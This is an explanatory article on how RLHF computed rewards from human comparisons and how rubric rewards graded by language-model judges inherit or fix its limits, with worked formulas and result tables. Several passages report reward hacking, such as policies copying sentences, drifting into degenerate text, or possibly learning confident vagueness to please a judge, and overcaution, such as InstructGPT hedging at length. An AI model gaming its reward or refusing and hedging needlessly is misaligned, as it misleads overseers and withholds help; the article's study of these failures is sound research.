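# Early human-feedback training and rubric rewards graded by reasoning models: which limits carry over

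## How human comparisons became a training reward, 2019–2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, a second network learns to score answers from their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring ones. Researchers at the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic developed the method for text between 2019 and 2022. Since 2025, many developers have turned instead to rubrics, which are written criteria for each prompt. Programs or another language model check answers against these criteria. Which weaknesses of the RLHF reward carry over to rubric rewards depends largely on how RLHF computed its score.

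A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it to imitate answers that people have written. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explained that this training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce every example, including bad ones. The alternative was to measure quality automatically. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It agreed with raters about 57 percent of the time on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but no more often than chance on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

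Asking people directly avoids the need for a formula. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected the method to have its largest advantage where people have rich intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules.

### From two answers to one score

The procedure starts with a prompt, such as a Reddit post to summarize. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces two answers by random sampling. A rater reads both and picks the better one. This judgement between two whole answers is called a pairwise comparison.

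Comparisons replaced scores for practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had first asked raters to score answers from 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently, scores could cluster at values such as 7 and 8, and raters' standards shifted as the policy changed. With comparisons, raters could choose between answers without sharing a scale.

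Once enough choices have come in, the researchers fit a scalar reward model to them. This is a copy of a language model in which a new last layer, instead of choosing the next token, returns a single number for the prompt and answer together. The Bradley–Terry model links those numbers to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

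Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), so A should win about 73 percent of the time; a difference of 2 predicts 88 percent, and a difference of 3 predicts 95. Fitting means adjusting the network so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

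Suppose the network currently scores answer A 1 point above answer B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments cancel when 73 of every 100 such comparisons go to A, so the score difference settles at 1. The fitted difference therefore reflects how often people pick one kind of answer over another. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models' predictions against held-out comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness judgements predicted win rates very accurately, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly underconfident.

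Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The teams set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

Raters can also compare more than two answers at once, which saves reading time. Ziegler and colleagues showed four and asked for the best. They modeled the probability of each choice as e^r for that answer divided by the sum of e^r over all four, a formula that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single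 pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

Some later work kept the Bradley–Terry model but dropped the separate reward network. Direct preference optimization, from 2023, trains the policy with a loss based on the same formula, as *InstructionCP* (2024) describes. The method is one of several that do not necessarily need a learned reward function.

### Training the policy, and the penalty for drift

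Once the reward model is in place, training continues without people. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score well. The score is now the training reward, the quantity that training is meant to increase. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human choices and then scored two million answers.

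A reward model fitted to one range of text can go badly wrong outside it, and a policy under pressure to raise its score will tend to leave that range. The standard safeguard was a charge for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and at β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used in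 their main runs, that answer loses 0.15 from its score. Their larger final policy had a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7, and moving that far from the starting model improved the average score only if the average reward rose by more than 0.7.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it in style tasks to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the raters judged only the style. Without the penalty, a policy they trained toward positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

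However, the penalty cannot correct a wrong score. Ziegler and colleagues showed that the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in an answer's score would make that answer about seven times too likely relative to its rivals. In their tests, PPO did not fully reach this optimum, which reduced the effect. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward while the policy stayed close to natural English. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep, so nobody stopped the run before it finished.

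Bai and colleagues set the coefficient of the KL penalty at 0.001, which typically kept the total penalty below 0.1, and thought it might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to each token and mixed in some of the original next-token training, because RLHF alone had lowered their models' results on several public benchmarks.

### Four projects and their raters

In a small 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, freelancers hired through Scale AI compared samples of model-written text. They judged continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment or vivid physical description, and they also judged summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers gave them a page of instructions and some 50 to 100 labeled examples. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy that raters preferred over the original model 88 percent of the time on sentiment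 and 86 percent on description. Summarization went less well. The policies raters liked best copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues had collected judgements continuously while the policy trained, which made careless rating hard to catch in time. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, switched to large batches and worked more closely with the raters, whom they recruited through the freelance platform Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge. New raters received paid training and then kept in touch with the researchers through a shared chat room. Before comparing two summaries, and without having seen the original post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. A policy trained with this feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters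 (the adjustable numbers in a network), beat the human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) listed the time and compute it required as a limitation. Raters worked thousands of hours, and training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. The paper also reported that raters liked the summaries less once training had pushed the reward model's score too far, and that the reward model favored longer summaries.

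Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, screened for how well they recognized harmful or sensitive material, rated the answers. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

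The InstructGPT team listed several limitations. Most comparisons had a single rater, so the data seldom showed where raters disagreed. The raters were mostly English-speaking contractors, who did not represent the people who would use the models or be affected by them. InstructGPT hedged at length on simple questions, perhaps because the team had asked raters to reward humility about what one knows. It also followed most harmful instructions, because the team had told raters to put helpfulness first when judging training data.

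Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters the most freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers screened workers for good writing but did not try to filter out those whose choices differed from the researchers' own. In one task, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could explore how badly a conversation might go. In the last phase, the team updated reward models and policies about once a week for about five weeks. They collected new comparisons from the updated policies to cover high-scoring answers, where earlier reward models had been least reliable.

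The authors reported several problems with this approach. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with links that did not work. The data from the second task showed what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request, and some early policies answered any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. As scores rose, they also became less reliable measures of what people actually preferred.

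| Project | Task | Human judgements | Reward model (parameters) | Policy (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style; summaries | 5,000 best-of-four choices per style task; up to 60,000 per summary task | 774 million | 774 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General instructions | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | 6 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
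| Bai and colleagues | Open-ended dialogue | About 162,000 comparisons | 13 million to 52 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |

The third column mixes units. The 33,000 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each rater saw, but those pairs provide less independent information than the same number of separate comparisons would.

### What one number leaves out

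A rater who prefers one summary to another applies some standard, but the resulting score does not record it. Stiennon and colleagues wrote their standard down in instructions that named six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and faithfulness to the essence of the post. They gave more weight to qualities higher on the list but acknowledged that they had no firm rule for trading one off against another. The reward model received only the raters' choices, not the instructions.

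One of their examples compares two summaries of a Reddit post by a user anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary covered more of the post but misstated her doubts, while the second was accurate but missed the general point. Four raters chose the first and three the second. A reward model that matched those seven votes exactly would score the first summary 0.29 higher. It would give the same 0.29 if the raters had shared one standard and split four to three because they found the summaries almost equally good. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the next vote, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding what the policy should do, because differing standards leave a question of priorities to settle.

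A reward score also omits the reasons for a preference. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. The first was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The second was a fluent explanation with wrong figures, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models scored the second much higher. Its detail, tone or apparent accuracy could have raised its score, but the score alone doesn't show which. Bai and colleagues noted that a person wrote the second reply, while the reward models had been trained only on machine-written text, so this case may be unusually hard.

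The reward model gives a whole answer one score, after the last token, and that score does not show which sentence was wrong. The model can still detect small changes. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. But if the only mistake in a thirteen-sentence answer is in the last sentence, the policy receives a lower reward for all thirteen, and training has to separate the faulty sentence from the rest by averaging over many other answers.

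Researchers collected some of the missing information but used little of it in training. Bai and colleagues let workers record how strong each preference was, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether an answer invented facts, broke an explicit constraint or gave harmful advice, but they used these marks to evaluate finished models and trained the reward model on rankings alone. Stiennon and colleagues likewise scored finished summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence, with a written description of what earned a 1, a 4 or a 7.

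Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that raters could describe what was wrong with a summary, or correct it, instead of choosing the better of several summaries. They reasoned that two raters who disagree about the worst fault in a text may still accept that the other has found a real fault.

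## Rubric rewards: written criteria for each prompt

A rubric states the standard that a rater's choice leaves unstated. Each criterion has a weight, and a program or a judge (a language model that scores answers) decides whether an answer meets it. These decisions determine the training reward, so there is no need to first fit a reward model to people's choices.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Two of its seven criteria are essential. The answer must apply the standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, and must recommend giving only about 150 at first. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and correct use of the patient's measurements.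 An optional criterion covers the meaning of one laboratory value. The last criterion describes a pitfall, leaving out the danger of correcting the acidity too fast.

### From criteria to a score

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

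Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Both sums cover every criterion in the rubric. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

The team set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In a rubric with one criterion of each type, the weights total 2.9. An answer that misses only the optional criterion scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. One that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66.

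That second score is too high. The instructions for generating the medical rubrics said that a response without an essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum can't enforce this. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric total 5.3, so an answer with the wrong dose that met every other criterion would score 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Under this rule, the 0.66 becomes 0.

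In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their category labels and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This method needs no numerical weights, and the judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying. However, the rating does not show which criteria the answer missed, so the method loses some of the transparency that a rubric offers over a scalar reward model.

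Giving a pitfall a negative weight in the explicit formula can push the score above 1. In the four-criterion example, a weight of −0.9 for the pitfall would reduce the total weight to 1.1, and a faultless answer would score 2.0 / 1.1, or 1.82. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a good answer earns the points. Their published bicarbonate example has the opposite wording, with a weight of −1 for not mentioning the danger. Anyone applying the positive weight would have to reverse that wording first, or responses would earn points for omitting the danger.

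HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, keeps the negative points. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer loses points for each listed fault it contains. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, an answer's score is its total points divided by the positive points available, so a complete and faultless answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0. That paper averages the scores over all conversations and then clips the average to between 0 and 1, while the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score. Clipping each score in training would give a useless answer and a harmful one the same reward of 0.

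### From scores to updates

Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO. PPO usually needs an additional network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of a group of answers instead. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), the judge scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

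A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ).

The small constant δ prevents division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The table applies this to five answers to one prompt, using the four-criterion rubric. The first column of scores uses Gunjal and colleagues' positive phrasing, and the second uses negative points, as in HealthBench.

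| The answer's only fault | Score, +0.9 for avoiding the pitfall | Score, −0.9 for falling into it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.54 |
| Misses the optional criterion | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.74 |
| Misses the important criterion | 0.76 | 0.65 | −0.32 |
| Falls into the pitfall | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.85 |
| Misses the essential criterion | 0.66 | 0.50 | −1.12 |

Training makes an answer that scores 0.76 less likely if the other answers in its group scored higher on average. Phrasing the criteria positively or negatively doesn't change the advantages, as long as the scores aren't clipped. One set of scores is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and GRPO's normalization removes both the multiple and the constant.

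A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it can cancel out a criterion's weight. If 16 answers differ on a single criterion, which only one of them meets, that answer's advantage is 3.87 whatever the criterion's weight. An optional detail worth 0.10 then moves the policy as strongly as an essential fact worth 0.34. Weights affect the update only when the answers in a group differ on more than one criterion. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*).

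If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal and colleagues calculated how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If the policy succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers, all eight fail 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). The policy therefore learns least from the hardest prompts. A rubric gives partial credit, which breaks many of these ties. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite questions for a search system. Under their graded scheme, 44 percent of groups had some variation in reward, compared with 6.5 percent under a pass-or-fail one. The share of answers found among the top three results improved by up to 6 percent.

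Rubric rewards keep one weakness of the scalar reward model. A rubric may identify the exact claim that an answer got wrong, but Bansal and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes newer methods that add to the basic recipe by tracing each criterion to the reasoning step, or even the tokens, responsible for meeting it.

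Developers also disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty from the earlier period. Yu and colleagues trained without it, while Bansal and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.1 to stop their model from drifting into degenerate text that satisfied the rubric. Stiennon and colleagues used half that value in their main runs.

### What a program can decide

Some criteria can be checked by a program instead of a judge. A program can count words, look for a required keyword, compare a number or a date with its target, or run unit tests on code. It gives the same result every time, and the policy can't change that result with persuasive wording. Language models are unreliable at tasks such as checking whether a text contains the letter R at least three times.

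If a rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, and a program checks it by comparing the answer with a known correct one, the formula reduces to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues note that developers already use this reward for mathematics and code, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An exact-answer reward is therefore a rubric with a single verifiable criterion. If a judge decides the match instead, the formula stays the same, but the verdict is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

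Most open-ended prompts need some criteria that a program can check and others that a judge must grade. Yu and colleagues at Huawei sent each criterion to one or the other. For a verifiable criterion, a language model extracted the relevant value from the answer and a program compared it with the target. The extracting model did not see the target, because it might have copied the value from there instead of finding it in the answer. Their policy answered questions about images, and the judge did not see the image, because it might have worked out the solution itself and credited an answer that had not stated it.

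The paper compares this reward with exact-answer rewards on three training sets. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 with exact-answer rewards to 77.7 with this reward on the first set, from 76.4 to 78.1 on the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 on the third. These gains are modest, and both methods' scores come from whichever saved version of the model did best on those same benchmarks, which tends to inflate them.

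Bansal and colleagues instead used a weighted average of the two sources' total scores as the reward. A program scored how well each rewritten question retrieved passages containing the answer, and a judge scored the question against a four-criterion rubric.

The best-known mixed scheme is older and comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025). They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, to write checklists of yes-or-no requirements for 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots, and to give each requirement an importance weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored every answer on every requirement, also from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program could check a requirement exactly, they counted its result as 0 or 100 and averaged it with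 the model's score.

Each check can catch the other's mistakes. In Viswanathan and colleagues' example of a translation into Spanish, one answer was a garble of several languages. The program passed it, and the judge gave it 100 without a checklist but 0 with one. However, averaging the two scores means that when a program correctly fails an answer, a mistaken judge can restore half the credit. Yu and colleagues' routing avoids this because the program alone decides the criteria it can check.

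The team used the checklist scores to choose preferred answers, not as rewards in GRPO. They sampled two answers to each instruction, kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, and marked the answer with the higher weighted average as preferred. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization. This is essentially the old pairwise method with a rubric replacing the rater, so it tests the two kinds of signal fairly directly. For comparison, two scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist each chose the preferred answers instead.

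| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model obeys detailed constraints, while the other two benchmarks report win rates on general requests. A fifth benchmark, IFEval, mostly tests format rules. On IFEval, checklists raised the share of prompts with every instruction obeyed from 75.0 to 77.3 percent under lenient grading and from 72.5 to 72.6 percent under strict grading. Only checklists produced gains on all five benchmarks. The paper's title claims more than the table supports, because Skywork did better on both benchmarks of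 general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists helped most where the user had stated requirements that could be listed.

The programs' contribution is less certain. On FollowBench, the policy scored 73.8 without programs, 73.6 without the judge and 75.3 with both. When training started from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, the policy scored higher without programs (55.3) than with them (51.7). Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations scored higher than both, at 55.8.

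Viswanathan and colleagues also found that checklists were worse than scalar reward models at predicting people's preferences. On the safety portion of RewardBench, a test of such predictions, checklists picked the preferred answer 71.4 percent of the time, against 93.0 percent for Skywork. They warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. Predicting raters' choices well is evidently different from producing good training results.

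The method also required a lot of compute, with grading taking about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per requirement instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit.

### How much the written criteria add

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using rubric scores directly as the reward. They assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones, both from reference answers. Rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and for implicit aggregation they prompted it to give a rating without written reasoning.

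Implicit aggregation produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over the same judge rating each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It also did better overall than the explicit formula, whose fixed weights the paper describes as brittle. The most successful reward in the study therefore does not record which criteria an answer met.

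Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt (correct information, a complete answer, no unnecessary length and practical usefulness) worked less well than using rubrics written for each prompt. The team attributes this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and how answers to it usually fail. For example, a judge given the criterion "The response contains correct information" has to work out the right bicarbonate dose, whereas the prompt-specific rubric supplies it.

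A smaller experiment separated the effect of the written criteria from the effect of knowing a good answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9 percent when the reward was the judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, and 31.7 percent when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. With rubrics written by o3-mini, the policy scored 32.0 percent if o3-mini had not seen a reference answer and 35.9 percent if it had. With the physicians' rubrics, it scored 34.8 percent. Fine-tuning on expert answers, without reinforcement learning, gave a score of only 20.4 percent.

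On these figures, written criteria and reference answers each add about 8 points over a plain rating, and together they add 12. The 0.3-point gap between the weakest rubric method and the comparison with a reference is too small, on 1,000 prompts, to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that the rubric method significantly surpassed it. The 1.1-point lead of machine-written over physician-written rubrics doesn't mean much either, because apparently the same setup, with o3-mini and reference answers, scored 35.9 in this experiment and 37.2 in another in the paper. In that second experiment, removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8 and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, so the benefit seems to come from having specific criteria and much less from ranking them.

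Rubrics tended to help weaker judges more, though the pattern was uneven. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the training judge, rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0 percent under plain ratings to 26.7 percent. The gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers also had judges of various sizes rate about 3,000 pairs, each containing a clinician-approved answer and a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, especially the small ones. A small judge may not know the right dose, but it can often tell whether an answer mentions the 150 milliequivalents that a rubric specifies.

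The HealthBench comparisons have a serious limitation because GPT-4o-mini both judged responses during training and graded the final models. If it tends to credit vague or confident statements, the policy could learn to produce them and score higher without giving better answers. GPT-4o-mini also judged the policies trained on plain ratings, so the overlap does not obviously favor rubrics. But HealthBench itself consists of rubrics, so training to satisfy this judge's reading of written criteria is closer to the test than training to earn a general rating. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller, but it is better evidence because grading there depends on the chosen option. A program looked for that option, and a model other than GPT-4o-mini was used only when the program could not find it.

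### Who writes the rubrics

Experts still write the rubrics that other researchers treat as the standard. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, and that lawyers and finance specialists have produced similar collections for their fields. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, has detailed rules for writing criteria. Each criterion must be a complete sentence that a judge can mark as met or not met, and writers should avoid partial credit wherever possible. A criterion can add or subtract at most 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. The writers receive several machine-written answers to each question to test whether the criteria are clear.

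Few projects can pay for this across the tens of thousands of prompts that training requires, so language models write most training rubrics. The quality of a rubric depends partly on what the model is shown. The simplest method is to show it the instruction and ask for a checklist, but the result may only repeat the instruction in pieces. Viswanathan and colleagues got better checklists by first generating answers of varying quality with four smaller models, then asking for every way those answers could fail. On FollowBench, policies trained with these checklists scored 75.3, compared with 72.8 for policies trained with the simpler kind.

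Gunjal and colleagues gave the model that wrote the rubrics a reference answer. Without one, the choice of model made little difference to the HealthBench score, which was 34.2 percent with rubrics by GPT-4o, 32.4 with o3-mini's and 31.9 with Qwen-7B-Instruct's. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to propose criteria independently and merged them into one list. They also restricted which programs a rubric could call for each task, so that the writing model could not reduce a matter of judgement to a true-or-false value and label it verifiable.

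Other teams use a small amount of expert time and let models extend the experts' work. Bansal and colleagues had specialists grade roughly 100 rewritten questions and explain their grades, then condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria for use on every prompt. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores ranked rewrites in the order the specialists preferred. Chen and colleagues describe a related method in which a model drafts the rubric and an expert corrects it once.

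Several 2026 projects still use pairwise comparisons, according to the same survey. They turn old preference data into criteria by showing a model one preferred and one rejected answer and asking it to write down how they differ. Some projects revise the rubric during training. One method compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy at each step and adds criteria for the differences it finds. In another, a single model learns to write both the answers and the rubrics used to grade them. When the criteria change during training, a higher score later does not by itself show that the answers have improved.

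## Reasoning models as judges and the errors they miss

A rubric states what an answer should contain, but for most criteria a judge still has to decide whether the answer contains it. In Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, the judge rated answers without writing anything first. Many newer judges are reasoning judges, which write out extended thinking before giving a verdict. Raters in the early projects sometimes rewarded answers that only looked right, and the scalar reward models fitted to their choices could pick up the same preference. A judge that checks an answer step by step could avoid this error if it can work out or look up what is right.

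### How a reasoning judge is made

The easiest method is to prompt an existing reasoning model. The developer shows it a question and one or more answers, and asks it to think before giving a verdict. Open reasoning models usually learned to reason by training on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) that this training did not explicitly target judging, so it is unclear how well the skill transfers.

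Another method is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers with a known preference and asked a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain why the preferred answer was better. They then trained Qwen models on about 8,700 of these explanations. Showing the strong model the verdict before it writes the explanation carries a risk. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also put the correct verdict in some of their judge's prompts, and the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

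Reinforcement learning can then improve the judge further if each pair is labeled with the better answer. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with the label, and GRPO makes the more successful attempts more likely. RM-R1 used a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge can receive the full reward for a correct verdict reached for a bad reason.

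The labels used to train a judge need not come from people. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and the team used that reply as the worse answer to the original. A reply to a slightly different question is probably easier to spot than a false claim in a reply to the right question, so the chat pairs may give a judge little practice at finding the errors that misled early raters.

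J1's main version compares two answers, and such judges often change their verdict when the answers swap places. In one test, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 44 percent of pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge still did so on 22 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time, which is what rubric rewards usually need. It learned from the same pairs, with a reward of 1 whenever it scored the better answer higher. The order of the answers can't affect this judge, but the 70-billion-parameter version gave both answers the same score on 14 percent of pairs.

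Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, built a judge that writes something close to its own rubric. Their DeepSeek-GRM (for "generative reward model") first writes principles for the question at hand, then critiques each answer against them and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The team sampled several critiques for each question, discarded those that led to wrong scores, and dropped questions that the model always judged correctly. They fine-tuned the model on what remained, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. They ran the finished judge up to 32 times and added the results to get finer scores. They also trained a scalar model to recognize poor critiques and used it to guide how the scores were combined.

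RM-R1 is instructed to write and apply a weighted rubric for open-ended requests. For mathematics, code and other questions that need several steps of inference, it is instructed to solve the problem itself and compare both answers with its own solution. J1 judges learned during training to outline criteria and write their own reference answers. Reasoning judges therefore try to produce the criteria and correct answer that a developer could otherwise give them.

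### Accuracy with and without thinking

Researchers usually test judges on pairs of answers where one is known to be better, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The cleanest comparison tests the same model with its thinking switched on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran this comparison with small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, ran it with models from several developers on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, with tasks ranging from recalling statutes to drafting indictments.

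| Judge | Test | Accuracy without thinking (%) | Accuracy with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Legal questions | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal questions | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Legal questions | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Legal questions | 82.3 | 83.0 |
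| Claude Opus 4.7 | Legal questions | 86.2 | 86.9 |

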